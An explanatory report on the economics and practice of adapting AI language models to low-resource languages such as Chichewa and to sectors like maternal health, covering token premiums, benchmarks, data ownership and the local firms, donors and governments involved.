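# Who adapts AI models to needs their developers have no market reason to serve

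## How AI models are built and where they can be changed

Adapting an AI model means changing an existing model, or the instructions and software around it, so that it serves people or tasks its developer did not plan for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The few companies that can afford this tune their models mainly for the languages and industries that bring in revenue. Ministries, charities, universities and small firms do much of the remaining work, and how much they can adapt a model depends on which parts of it they can access.

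A clinic in rural Malawi might want a model to advise pregnant women in Chichewa, the national language. The Health Ministry already runs a free hotline, Chipatala Cha Pa Foni ("health centre by phone"), staffed day and night by 22 health workers, according to African Arguments' *I did it all on a phone*. Demand has outgrown it, with calls rising from about 400 a day to more than 20,000 early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A chatbot in English would do little to meet that demand. The 2008 census, cited in Translators without Borders' *Language data for Malawi*, found that 26 percent of Malawians over 14 could speak English. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), from a Microsoft project on adding languages to models, gives a figure below 4 percent for the whole population. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of speaking English, but on either one, most of the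 clinic's patients need Chichewa.

Several parties could make the model work, each at a different point in its construction. The clinic could write instructions for an existing chatbot, a university group could retrain a model, and the company that built the model could train its next version on more Chichewa.

### From raw text to a working assistant

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. After "a pregnant woman with heavy bleeding should go to the", a good model assigns a high probability to "hospital" and a low one to "market". The probabilities depend on a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how strongly each unit in the model's network affects the next. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. During training,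 it compares the model's prediction with the text that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A tokenizer, a fixed component that comes with the model, splits the text into them. Common English words usually become one token each, while words in a language that was scarce in the developer's text tend to break into several. A language's token premium is the number of tokens it needs to say something divided by the number English needs to say the same thing. If Chichewa had a token premium of two, a question in Chichewa would cost twice as much as the same question in English on a service that charges by the token, and the answer would take about twice as long to appear. The developer chooses the tokenizer before training begins. A group that holds the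 weights can add tokens later, but they are useless until the model is trained further to use them. A customer of somebody else's service cannot change the tokenizer.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer gathers text from across the internet, cleans it, and trains the model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns the grammar, facts and habits in the text. Chichewa is at a disadvantage at this stage because it is a low-resource language, meaning that it has little digital text to train on. The World Bank Data Lab (2025) counts more than 20 million speakers and describes the language as almost absent from the digital world. The number of speakers is generally a poor guide to how much digital text a language has. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist interviewed in Stanford University's *How AI is leaving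 non-English speakers behind*, contrasts Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but extensive documentation.

Only the developer controls pretraining. Outsiders can offer material for it, though the developer may not use it. Nyasa Times' *Malawi Set for AI Breakthrough* (2026) reported that the World Bank has been collecting Chichewa from local radio stations, media houses and government platforms for use in AI models. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also do continued pretraining, which means training the existing model further on plain text. For the clinic, that would be text in Chichewa. The model a local project starts from is called its base model, and the choice of base model determines much about the final model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build a fully open AI search system, notes that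 people who hold only the weights cannot rebuild the model from a different mix of data, change the objective of pretraining, or try another architecture. They would need the developer's data and training recipes, which many developers keep to themselves.

A model that has only been pretrained gives poor advice. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, such as questions from pregnant women paired with answers that a midwife has approved. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or score answers and the training process rewards the kind they prefer. A local group that has the developer's fine-tuned weights can then fine-tune the model again with its own examples.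 Without the weights, it can do so only if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and such services can end. OpenAI is winding down its service. According to its customer notice, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, and the models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

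Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer with care. In a health assistant, care might mean telling a woman with a dangerous symptom to go to a clinic instead of guessing at the cause. Researchers measure refusals with the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. Safety training uses the same methods as other fine-tuning and changes the same weights, so a local project that retrains a model to improve its Chichewa can unintentionally weaken its safety training.

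After training, the weights stay fixed and people steer the model with text. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android phone. Its system prompt tells the model that the user is a clinician, and instructs it to give concrete first steps of treatment before any advice to refer the patient and to prefer locally available options. Ren withdrew an earlier prompt in English and Swahili because the project had not evaluated the assistant in Swahili. The assistant is still a research prototype, and no clinic uses it yet.

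A related tool, the run-time policy, is a set of rules written in ordinary language and given to a model when it is used, without retraining. For the clinic, it might list the medicines the assistant may discuss and the symptoms that always call for a nurse. Whoever builds the service can write the prompt and the policy, and can usually adjust a few settings too. In *Human review for post-training improvement of low-resource language performance* (2024), researchers in Malawi made five versions of a Chichewa chatbot by varying the system prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. They had 24 community health volunteers talk to the chatbots and 22 others rate the transcripts.

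Builders can also use retrieval-augmented generation, which adds relevant text from documents to the prompt without changing the model's weights. MAM-AI searches 87 clinical guidelines for the three passages that best match the midwife's question and adds them to the prompt. According to NVIDIA, Ulangizi, a farming assistant for Malawi built on Microsoft's cloud, does something similar with the agriculture ministry's 450-page manual and replies over WhatsApp in English or Chichewa.

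A guard model is a separate model that checks messages or answers against safety rules and can block them. Bengio and colleagues treat such filters as part of the AI system, meaning the finished product, rather than part of the model inside it. The company that runs a commercial service therefore chooses the service's guard models, though customers can usually add their own. A clinic that runs its own model has to find a guard model that can handle Chichewa and install it itself.

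### Open weights and hosted models

Most of these possibilities depend on who has the weights. A model has open weights if its trained parameters are public, so that anyone can run it and change it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the release to include the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A hosted model is one that users reach only through its developer's or a cloud company's servers.

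Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source in the usual sense. Many releases described as open leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

| | Open weights on the user's own machines | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the parameters? | Everyone with a copy | The developer, sometimes with a cloud company |
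| Who sees the use? | Whoever runs the copy | The company that runs the servers |
| Who can withdraw access? | Nobody, once a copy is on the user's machine | The developer or the cloud company |
| Who can undo a safeguard? | Anyone with a copy and the skill to retrain it | The company; customers can change only what it allows |

For a maternity clinic, the second row may matter most. Questions about a pregnancy are private, and a model on the clinic's own machine can answer them without sending them anywhere. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models at home, describes control over where a model runs and where the data goes as one of the main benefits of open models. If the clinic rented a server instead, it could still change the model but would have to trust another company with its data.

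According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of hosted models can check who their customers are, watch for misuse and enforce rules of use, while nobody can do this centrally for open weights. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can also fix it for every user at once or take the model down. If the weights are public, the flaw remains in each copy until its holder replaces it. But a central update can change answers that a clinic has already tested, and the clinic may have no way to keep the old version.

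Open weights appeal to people who fear losing access to a model mainly because they can keep the copy they download. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls on advanced AI, treats open models as a hedge against the loss of access to closed ones. This hedge covers only models that have already been downloaded. *Project Greenhouse* warns that a developer may keep its next model private or attach stricter terms to it, and an organisation that relies on retraining each new release would then be left with an ageing model. Licences can also forbid certain uses of open weights, although Özcan and colleagues note that developers often struggle to enforce these restrictions.

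Someone who has a model's weights still needs a machine that can run them. MAM-AI uses a small Google model that takes up 3.66 gigabytes when compressed and fits on a phone. The largest open models need data-centre hardware.

### Language, culture and sector

Language is the simplest need that local projects try to meet. The model has to understand what people write or say and reply in words they understand. Support for the standard written language is often not enough. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal-health assistant for several Indian states whose users send short, incomplete questions on WhatsApp and mix languages within them. According to Devex, developers of an HIV chatbot for girls and women in South Africa found that the models did not recognise a common local word for a sexually transmitted disease in men. A model can have such gaps even in a language it otherwise handles well,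 because usage varies with both place and field, as the Center for Global Development observes.

Some needs concern whether an answer fits a community's culture and values. Koyejo recalls machine-translated Vietnamese in which each word made sense but the whole was culturally wrong. Designers can also have the wrong user in mind. In *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai*, Hameed, Umar and colleagues (2025) studied a maternal-health chatbot with 48 pregnant women in Lahore, Pakistan, in a population where people share phones, families make decisions together and many women read with difficulty. A chatbot designed for one literate woman with her own phone would suit few of them, however good its Urdu. People in the same community also disagree about values, on matters such as contraception, so somebody has to decide whose view the model should follow.

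A sector need comes from the rules, facts and working conditions of a field. *MATRI* is meant to answer routine questions from sound information and recognise symptoms that need same-day or immediate care, but not to diagnose. An assistant for midwives also has to know what the law allows a midwife to do, which drugs the clinic stocks and how far away the nearest hospital is. Ren's guidelines for Zanzibar therefore include national standards on midwives' scope of practice alongside those of the World Health Organization.

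In practice the needs overlap. Vaccine advice in Nigeria has to address a rumour that vaccination causes infertility, which *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) describes as one reason families hesitate. A good answer takes both medical knowledge and a sense of how to speak to a worried family. It is still useful to distinguish the needs, because meeting them takes different materials and different people. Training on large amounts of text can make a model fluent, but it will not teach the model which tests a district clinic offers, or whether a woman can travel without first asking her husband's family. A model could advise her in faultless Chichewa to book an ultrasound scan that no clinic within a day's travel provides, and the mistake would be harder to notice because the advice was fluent.

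The clinic and its partners can adapt a model in three main ways. They can download one with open weights and retrain it on Chichewa text and local examples. They can leave the weights unchanged and steer the model with written policies at run time. Or they can work with the model's developer, supplying language data, test questions and expert judgement for the company to build into the model.

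## Why developers leave some needs unserved

A company that wants its model to work well in another language has to gather text, pay fluent speakers to write examples and check answers, and test the result. These are mostly fixed costs, meaning that the company spends about the same whether a thousand people use the new version or ten million. If profit is its only motive, it will serve a group of speakers only when

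*speakers × share who pay × margin per customer > fixed cost*

The margin is what remains of a customer's payment after the company has covered the cost of running the model for that customer.

A hypothetical language has 5 million speakers, 1 percent of whom would pay for an AI model adapted to it. At a margin of $20 a year on each of these 50,000 customers, the developer would earn $1 million a year. If adapting the model cost $2 million and the adaptation lasted for many years, the developer would recover its money after two. But developers often replace their models, and if each year's model needed the same work again, the developer would lose $1 million a year. It would break even with twice as many speakers or twice the share of paying customers. It would also break even with only 1 million speakers if 10 percent of them paid, so a smaller population can be a better market if its people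 are richer.

In practice, a company may add a language to win a government contract or improve its reputation. Its model may also gain some ability in a language at almost no extra cost, because the web pages the company was already collecting included text in that language.

### Large and small groups in one market

Economists studied such markets long before language models existed. In *Preference Externalities* (1999), Joel Waldfogel gives the example of someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota. A restaurant has fixed costs, so an Afghan restaurant will open only if enough other people in Fargo want the same food. Waldfogel calls it a preference externality when what consumers can buy depends on how many others in their market share their tastes.

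He tested the idea on 1997 data from 246 American radio markets. Black and white listeners had sharply different tastes in programming. Cities with more black residents had more stations aimed at black listeners, and a larger share of their black residents listened to the radio. A larger white population brought black listeners no such benefit, and may have reduced the number of stations aimed at them.

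A large group can also make a small one worse off. A typical American city has one major newspaper, whose editors have to decide which readers to write for. A Knowledge at Wharton article on Waldfogel's later book *The Tyranny of the Market* reports that black residents were less likely to subscribe in cities with larger white populations, where the paper catered more to white readers. Like the newspaper, a general-purpose language model is one product that has to serve everybody, and its developer divides a limited budget for data and testing among languages.

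The same article names two developments that ease the problem, larger markets and cheaper customisation. In *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), a review of the book on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen considered Waldfogel too pessimistic and thought satellite radio deserved more prominence. A satellite station can gather listeners from a whole country, so a taste that is rare in each town may still support a channel. Hosted AI models already have most of this benefit, because a company can sell to Chichewa speakers in both Lilongwe and Johannesburg. If all the world's speakers of a language are too few to cover the fixed cost of adapting a model, a larger market cannot help them, and either the cost has to fall or somebody else has to pay it.

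Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) point out in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* that a small group's limited choice of products does not by itself prove that the market is biased against it. If an adaptation costs $2 million and is worth only $1 million in total to its users, society loses nothing when the company declines to make it. But what people pay can be a poor measure of what a service is worth to them. A pregnant woman who cannot spare $20 may still gain a great deal from advice in her own language, and the health service may save money when she comes to the clinic in time. The company's revenue reflects neither benefit, so a ministry or charity can have good reason to fund an adaptation that would be unprofitable for the company.

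### How token premiums reduce the margin

The example so far assumed that every customer costs the same to serve. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each customer pays $30 a year and running the model for an English speaker costs $10, leaving the $20 margin. A token premium of two doubles the running cost to $20 and cuts the margin to $10, so the total margin from the 50,000 customers falls from $1 million to $500,000. At a premium of three the margin is zero, and no number of speakers could cover the fixed cost. A company that charges by the token passes the extra cost on to its customers, but then fewer of them can afford the service.

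*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compares the number of tokens per word in 20 African languages with the number in English. Somide ran professionally translated sentences in 19 of the languages through 11 tokenizers, and each language needed more tokens per word than English on every tokenizer. Nigerian Pidgin was missing from that set of sentences, but on a separate set of news texts it needed barely more tokens per word than English.

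For OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer, the median premium was 1.88. The highest was 8.92, for text in N'Ko, an alphabet for Bambara and related West African languages. Bambara in Latin letters had a premium of only 1.98. A tokenizer with few entries for a script breaks words in that script into very short pieces, sometimes single bytes, so the script can affect the premium more than the language does.

Somide also estimated the yearly bill for a chat service that handles a million queries a month, at prices from June 2026.

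| Text | Premium on GPT-5's tokenizer | Premium on Gemma 4's tokenizer | Yearly cost with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | $183,000 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 1.51 | $247,000 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 2.07 | $339,000 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 2.47 | $1,345,000 |
| N'Ko | 8.92 | 8.73 | $1,630,000 |

Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, had the lowest average premium of all, at 2.38 against 2.70 for GPT-5. Its lead comes from lower premiums for the Ethiopic script, which is used for Amharic and Tigrinya. African languages in Latin letters have slightly higher premiums on average with Gemma 4 than with GPT-5, and the premium for N'Ko is barely lower. Alibaba's Qwen 3 brings the N'Ko premium down to 5.96 with a much smaller vocabulary than Gemma 4's, so the high premium is not inevitable. Somide argues that the technique for adding a script is well understood and that the leading companies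 have lacked a commercial reason to use it.

Somide's measure probably overstates the premium for some languages, because it compares tokens per word, and a single Zulu word can express what takes a whole clause in English. Suppose a ten-word English sentence becomes six words in Zulu. At Somide's averages of 1.22 tokens per English word and 2.75 per Zulu word, the English sentence takes about 12 tokens and the Zulu one 16 or 17. Zulu would then need about a third more tokens than English, not the 2.26 times as many that Somide reports. His dollar figures have the same weakness, because they assume that every language uses the same number of words. This weakness is unlikely to account for the results for Amharic and N'Ko, where the differences are far larger and measures based on characters and bytes put the scripts in the same order.

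The price per token can matter as much as the number of tokens. In Somide's estimates, moving the Amharic service from GPT-5 to Gemma 4 cuts the yearly bill from $1,345,000 to $49,500. Gemma 4's better tokenizer cuts the bill to about a third, and its lower prices cut it to about a ninth of that, although the two models may not answer equally well. Cheaper models therefore make the token premium less of an obstacle. If the running cost for an English speaker in the invented example fell from $10 to $1, even the premium for N'Ko would leave a margin of about $21. The company would still have to recover the $2 million it spent on adaptation.

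A low premium also does not mean that a model performs well in the language. Somide compared the premiums of 15 languages with the test scores of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found almost no correlation (0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). Wolof had a premium of 1.52 but an average score of 37 percent, while Amharic scored 59 percent despite its premium of 7.36. He attributes the scores mainly to the amount of text in each language in the model's training data.

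### Web text and the number of speakers

African languages have very little text on the web. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) looks at FineWeb2, a collection of more than 4 billion web documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13.3 percent of the documents, and all African languages together for less than 0.5 percent.

Their report sorts African languages by how ready they are for inclusion in AI safety tests. The four levels are "fully ready", "mostly ready", "emerging" and "foundational support needed". A language's level depends on its available text, its scores on existing tests, its number of speakers and whether a country where it is spoken has a national AI policy. Apart from Nigerian Pidgin, only the 57 African languages in FLORES-200, a widely used set of translated sentences, could rise above the lowest level.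 Africa has more than 2,000 languages, so the report put nearly all of them in the lowest level without assessing them individually.

According to the report, GPT-4.1 averaged 81 out of 100 in English and 67 across 14 African languages on the same seven tasks. Gemma 3, an open-weight model, scored 79.5 in English and 52.6 in the African languages. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these scores are better evidence of the gap between English and the African languages in 2025 than of the gap now.

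*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) provides more recent evidence from 53 models and 30 languages. All three authors work for RWS, a language-services company that may benefit if customers believe models still need human linguists. They keep their test sentences private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the exact test.

In the translation part of M-GATE, a model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three smaller models from different companies compare the two English versions and score how much of the meaning survived. The sentences are deliberately difficult. In one, the speaker denies calling someone a liar while clearly hinting at it, and a translation loses marks if the hint disappears. The researchers convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. They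 also had three professional linguists score 300 of the pairs, and the linguists' average ratings correlated with those of the judging models at 0.78. The method can miss errors, because the translation back into English can undo a mistake made in the first translation.

Average scores closely followed each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that the researchers use as a stand-in for training data. Scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the share, so each tenfold increase in share went with a roughly equal gain in score. German, with about 6 percent of the pages, scored 0.88. Guarani, an official language of Paraguay with about 0.001 percent, scored 0.31. Maltese is an exception, scoring about 0.74 with a share of only 0.003 percent. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from being an official language of the European Union, which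 brings carefully translated texts and steady public investment.

A language with few speakers can have more text than one with many, as with Welsh and Swahili. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers and Tagalog about 80 million, yet Icelandic has almost four times Tagalog's share of Common Crawl, because the web in the Philippines is largely in English. Saraiki, a language of southern Punjab in Pakistan, also has many more speakers than Icelandic, but according to *Neural POS Tagging for the Low-Resource Saraiki* (2026), it still lacks labelled data and public software for the basic task of marking which words are nouns and which are verbs.

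Research follows a similar pattern. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of 1,902 papers on African languages, found only a weak link between a language's number of speakers and the number of papers about it. It attributes the differences in paper counts to institutional support, available data and language policy. All of these lower the fixed cost of adaptation. When a state, a university or a broadcaster has already produced and organised the text, a company can add the language for much less, and a few customers may cover the cost.

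### Whether the market will close the gap unaided

Schlaepfer (2026), a former Swiss diplomat who negotiated on technology policy at the United Nations, doubts that companies will reach most languages on their own as models improve. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, he argues that market forces have not brought the necessary investment and probably will not, and that the gap grows wider the longer it lasts.

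The results from M-GATE contradict part of this. From the earliest models tested to the latest, the average translation score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the nine high-resource languages other than English. The best recent models score about 0.74 on the low-resource group. The gap narrowed partly because high-resource languages had little room to improve, but that does not explain the large gain in low-resource translation. The pace of change is uncertain because the test includes few models from before 2025.

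Schlaepfer's argument is partly about what people gain from using AI, which translation scores cannot measure. People who already have a good model can use it to study, work and build businesses while others wait, and those advantages add up. The gap in model quality between two languages could therefore shrink while the gap in what their speakers have gained from AI keeps growing.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the market alone. A developer that trains a larger model on more of the web to please its main customers will probably also improve the model's performance in many small languages. Large groups would then be benefiting small ones, which Waldfogel did not find in radio. But Burkert and colleagues note that some developers leave out a language's data entirely while others deliberately invest in it, and some of the available data exists because of volunteers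 or public funding. Chenai Chair (2026), in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, writes that even modest amounts of good data can improve a model, but that progress has depended largely on whether someone makes a language a priority. Chair leads a data and research programme at Masakhane, a pan-African community of language researchers, and so has a stake in funding for language data. If modest amounts of data are enough, the fixed cost may be lower than companies assume, and a small outside contribution could make a language worth serving.

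The smallest and least documented languages are largely missing from the encouraging results. M-GATE includes only languages with settled spelling and a widely accepted written standard, which excludes Kurdish, for example. Some of its languages have few speakers but also have official backing, such as Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, which has about 170,000 speakers. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) places about 2,000 languages in its category of greatest need.

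Oshiwambo, which has more than a million speakers in Namibia and Angola, was still missing from Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator in September 2026, according to *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026). General-purpose models produce text in Oshiwambo, but the benchmark that would measure its quality is still only planned. Without such tests, a developer cannot tell whether its new model is better or worse in a language than the old one. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on translation between English and 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had never appeared in a major translation benchmark. No model combined high scores with consistent results across the languages. The models were not the newest and the test sentences came from the Bible, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would translate a conversation at a clinic.

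Progress in translation may not carry over to other uses of a language. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the resources that exist for each language, found that different tasks depend on different kinds of resources. In the second part of M-GATE, models judge whether sentences are grammatical, and most do little better than chance. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But linguists had chosen these sentences because other models had misjudged them. On more ordinary mistakes, the models that the researchers rechecked scored between 0.68 and 0.94. The grammar results are therefore a reason to have a fluent speaker check important texts, but only weak evidence that models write badly.

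M-GATE also does not test local knowledge. Its translation task starts from sentences in American English, and a model can translate them accurately into Kinyarwanda and back without any knowledge of Rwanda. More web text will not supply facts that are recorded only on paper or known only to a clinic's staff.

Professional uses divide a small market into even smaller ones. Suppose that 20,000 midwives speak the invented language and each brings in the $20 margin, for a total of $400,000 a year. With that money, the company would have to collect the national guidelines, pay clinicians to check the answers and repeat the work whenever the guidelines changed. Better translation would lower some of these costs, but a clinician would still have to decide whether the advice was right. If the checks cost $500,000 a year, the company would lose money on the midwives even if its next model spoke their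 language perfectly.

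## The communities, companies and states that adapt models

A need that brings a global developer no profit can still be worth meeting for somebody else, and most projects that adapt models to neglected needs rely on a local firm, a ministry or a donor. For example, a company that earned $400,000 a year from a service for midwives and spent $500,000 a year checking its advice would soon close the service. A health ministry could cover the missing $100,000, or a donor could pay to collect the guidelines and leave users to pay the running costs. A local firm that already employed clinicians who speak the midwives' language might do the checks for $300,000 and make a profit.

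### Volunteers and donors

Masakhane, the pan-African community of language researchers, started with very little money. Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*, recalls that before the pandemic people laughed at proposals for AI in African languages and said the continent needed internet access first. She now directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds projects with donors' money. Its backers include Google.org, the Gates Foundation, the British Foreign Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026).

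In 2026 the Masakhane African Languages Hub ran the LINGUA Africa competition with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and a Microsoft research group. It offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 and up to $400,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that more than 800 projects applied and 26 won. Some winners get computing credits but no cash, the Hub says.

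Several winners of Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* could help the clinic in Malawi. Four projects name Chichewa, including a voice service for health and farming from the Nyanja Health Research Institute and a legal service from the Women Lawyers Association of Malawi. A fifth lists Oshiwambo and Nyanja, the Zambian name for Chichewa. Five of the 26 winners are based outside Africa. The Hub announced the awards only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether any of these services will work. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, is further along. It retrained Meta's open-weight model Llama on Swahili to help answer text messages from pregnant women and new mothers.

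Volunteers supply much of the data for such work, and some of their most useful contributions are simple. The University of Pretoria's AfirkaLLM project asked people to list websites in African languages for the web archive Common Crawl. According to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), 85 contributors in 19 countries listed 700 addresses in 34 languages. The next crawl followed links from those addresses and added 343,000 pages in African languages, and the number of pages in Setswana almost quadrupled.

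The Pretoria group also found that some of the text it wanted was already in the archives under the wrong label. Developers choose training text using software that guesses the language of each page, so a Chichewa forum post labelled English is left out of the training data for a Chichewa model. The group helped build a test of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and dialects, each labelled by a speaker. The biggest general-purpose AI models scored about 24 points lower, out of 100, than specialised language detectors. A better detector can therefore add to a language's training data by finding text that already exists.

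### Who owns the data

Volunteers who publish their data cannot easily choose who benefits from it. GhanaNLP, a group that builds translation and speech tools for Ghanaian languages, released collections of Twi text for anyone to use. Its founder, Paul Azunre, says in GRACE's *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre* that Meta used the text to build a translation model that now competes with his own. Meta's model gives Twi speakers a second translation tool, but GhanaNLP has far less money to compete with it.

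Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand, controls its own data. The charity belongs to five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ, the national public broadcaster. Te Hiku trained software to transcribe spoken Māori on decades of its own radio archive and on clips that it asked people to record. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that the software gets 92 percent of the transcription right. The state pays for much of this work. A government fund for Māori digital technology supported Te Hiku when it built its first speech recogniser, Scoop reports, and the science ministry has financed its larger platform, Papa Reo, since 2020. Papa Reo is also meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools without giving up their data, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

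Te Hiku Media's terms of use are based on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori idea of guardianship. People who upload recordings to its transcription service remain the guardians of those recordings and decide, according to Māori custom, who else in their organisation may have them. The *Kaitiakitanga License* forbids anyone to use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. In the version for its programming tools, Te Hiku gives the reason: colonisation has held back Māori development, and simply opening the tools and data to everyone would continue colonisation in digital form. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works with Te Hiku, says in AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI* that the organisation refused when an American company asked to license the data.

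If these terms prevent a global developer from training on the recordings, its model will probably be worse at Māori, and Māori speakers who use it will get poorer answers. This drawback is easier to accept for a community that can build its own tools, as Te Hiku can with its archive, engineers and state funding. A language community with none of these may get no tools at all if it withholds its data.

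Communities may also withhold data because they fear it will help others police or surveil them. *Closing the gap* (Okolo and Tano, 2024) reports that police in Hungary and Romania misused translations of Romani to target Romani youth. Chair warns that states and companies can watch people more closely once software understands their language. A community with such fears may not want a model at all, however the profits are divided.

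Data-sharing terms can also fall between full openness and refusal. According to Okolo and Tano, Google worked with Howard University in the United States on a dataset of African American English that the university owns and manages.

All such arrangements depend on somebody having the right to speak for a language. In a debate summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, the legal scholar Melissa Omino distinguishes the people who keep a language alive from those who make datasets of it. She argues that the people who keep it alive should own the data, not just consent to its use. Chair has met families in which younger people wanted to record their language and elders said "absolutely not". She would involve official language councils and village leaders, and accept that some communities will refuse, but says she has no general answer to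 who owns a language.

### Local companies

Vambo AI, a startup in Johannesburg, released an open-weight model called MORENA in September 2026. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), Vambo trained it from scratch, and it covers 12 African languages as well as English and French. According to *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026), the computing took about 22,000 hours on a single type of NVIDIA chip and cost roughly $40,000. At the $20 margin in the earlier invented example, 2,000 paying customers would cover that sum. Salaries, data and failed experiments add to the fixed cost, but it is still far below that of a leading general-purpose model.

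MORENA predicts African text better than the 25 other models in the comparison, including a Google model eight times its size. It also needs fewer tokens than Google's Gemma 3 or Meta's Llama 3.2 for the same text. Predicting text well doesn't guarantee good answers to questions, and Vambo advises customers to fine-tune MORENA for their own purposes before using it. The company sells businesses access to its language tools and has also received grants. AI World puts these at about $300,000, from donors that include the Mastercard Foundation, the National Basketball Association and Meta.

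Lelapa AI, also in Johannesburg, sells language technology to businesses and non-profits and has raised $2.5 million from investors, according to *Lelapa brings AI talent back to Africa*. It used computing credits from Microsoft to train an earlier model, InkubaLM, on public datasets in five African languages, ITWeb reports. *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was adding synthetic speech to its products and preparing to sell outside Africa. Such expansion spreads the fixed cost of the technology over more customers, but may draw a small firm's attention away from the languages it started with.

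Sarvam AI in Bengaluru has a richer market. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) reports that the company's Epoch platform offers banks, government departments and startups two models for more than ten Indian languages, with the chips and software to train them further on their own data. The platform also supplies datasets on Indian law, government and finance, and aims to handle the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians speak. Customers can run the models they train on their own machines. Two state governments have agreed to test the technology in schools and public services.

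Soma, an open-weight model from the African company Amini, turns scans of records that exist only on paper into searchable text. It grew out of work on the archives of Barbados, which hold millions of pages on the history of Atlantic slavery. The model runs on one graphics chip, so a government can process its records without sending them abroad. Amini (2026) reports that Soma processes 15,000 pages an hour at a computing cost of $0.22 per thousand pages. At those rates, one chip could read a million pages in under three days for $220. People would still have to find, scan and check the pages, which probably costs much more. Amini is now doing similar work on Botswana's geological records.

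A ministry of health could use such a tool on old treatment manuals or district records and give the text to a model through retrieval. Soma made fewer errors on average than four other open models in a test on ten African languages, including Swahili and Wolof. But an average doesn't show whether the errors are in place names or in drug doses, where they matter more.

### Governments

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, gives selected Indian teams subsidised computing and money for research expenses. One team, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, launched a language model and a speech generator under the name Chariot-1 in November 2026. Chariot trained both from scratch in India, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The official statement, as IANS reports it, does not include the cost or any organisation that already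 uses the models.

Chariot's most interesting contribution may be a method for reducing the token premium. Twelve Indian scripts contain 1,012 characters between them, many of which correspond to one another. Chariot's software, IndicShift, maps them onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, so what a model learns from one script can help it with another. OpenAI's tokenizer needs up to 2.5 times as many tokens as IndicShift does for the same Indian text. With the same amount of computing, a model using IndicShift performs 5 to 8 percent better in Indian languages. Chariot has released IndicShift for others to use, so smaller groups can benefit without a government contract.

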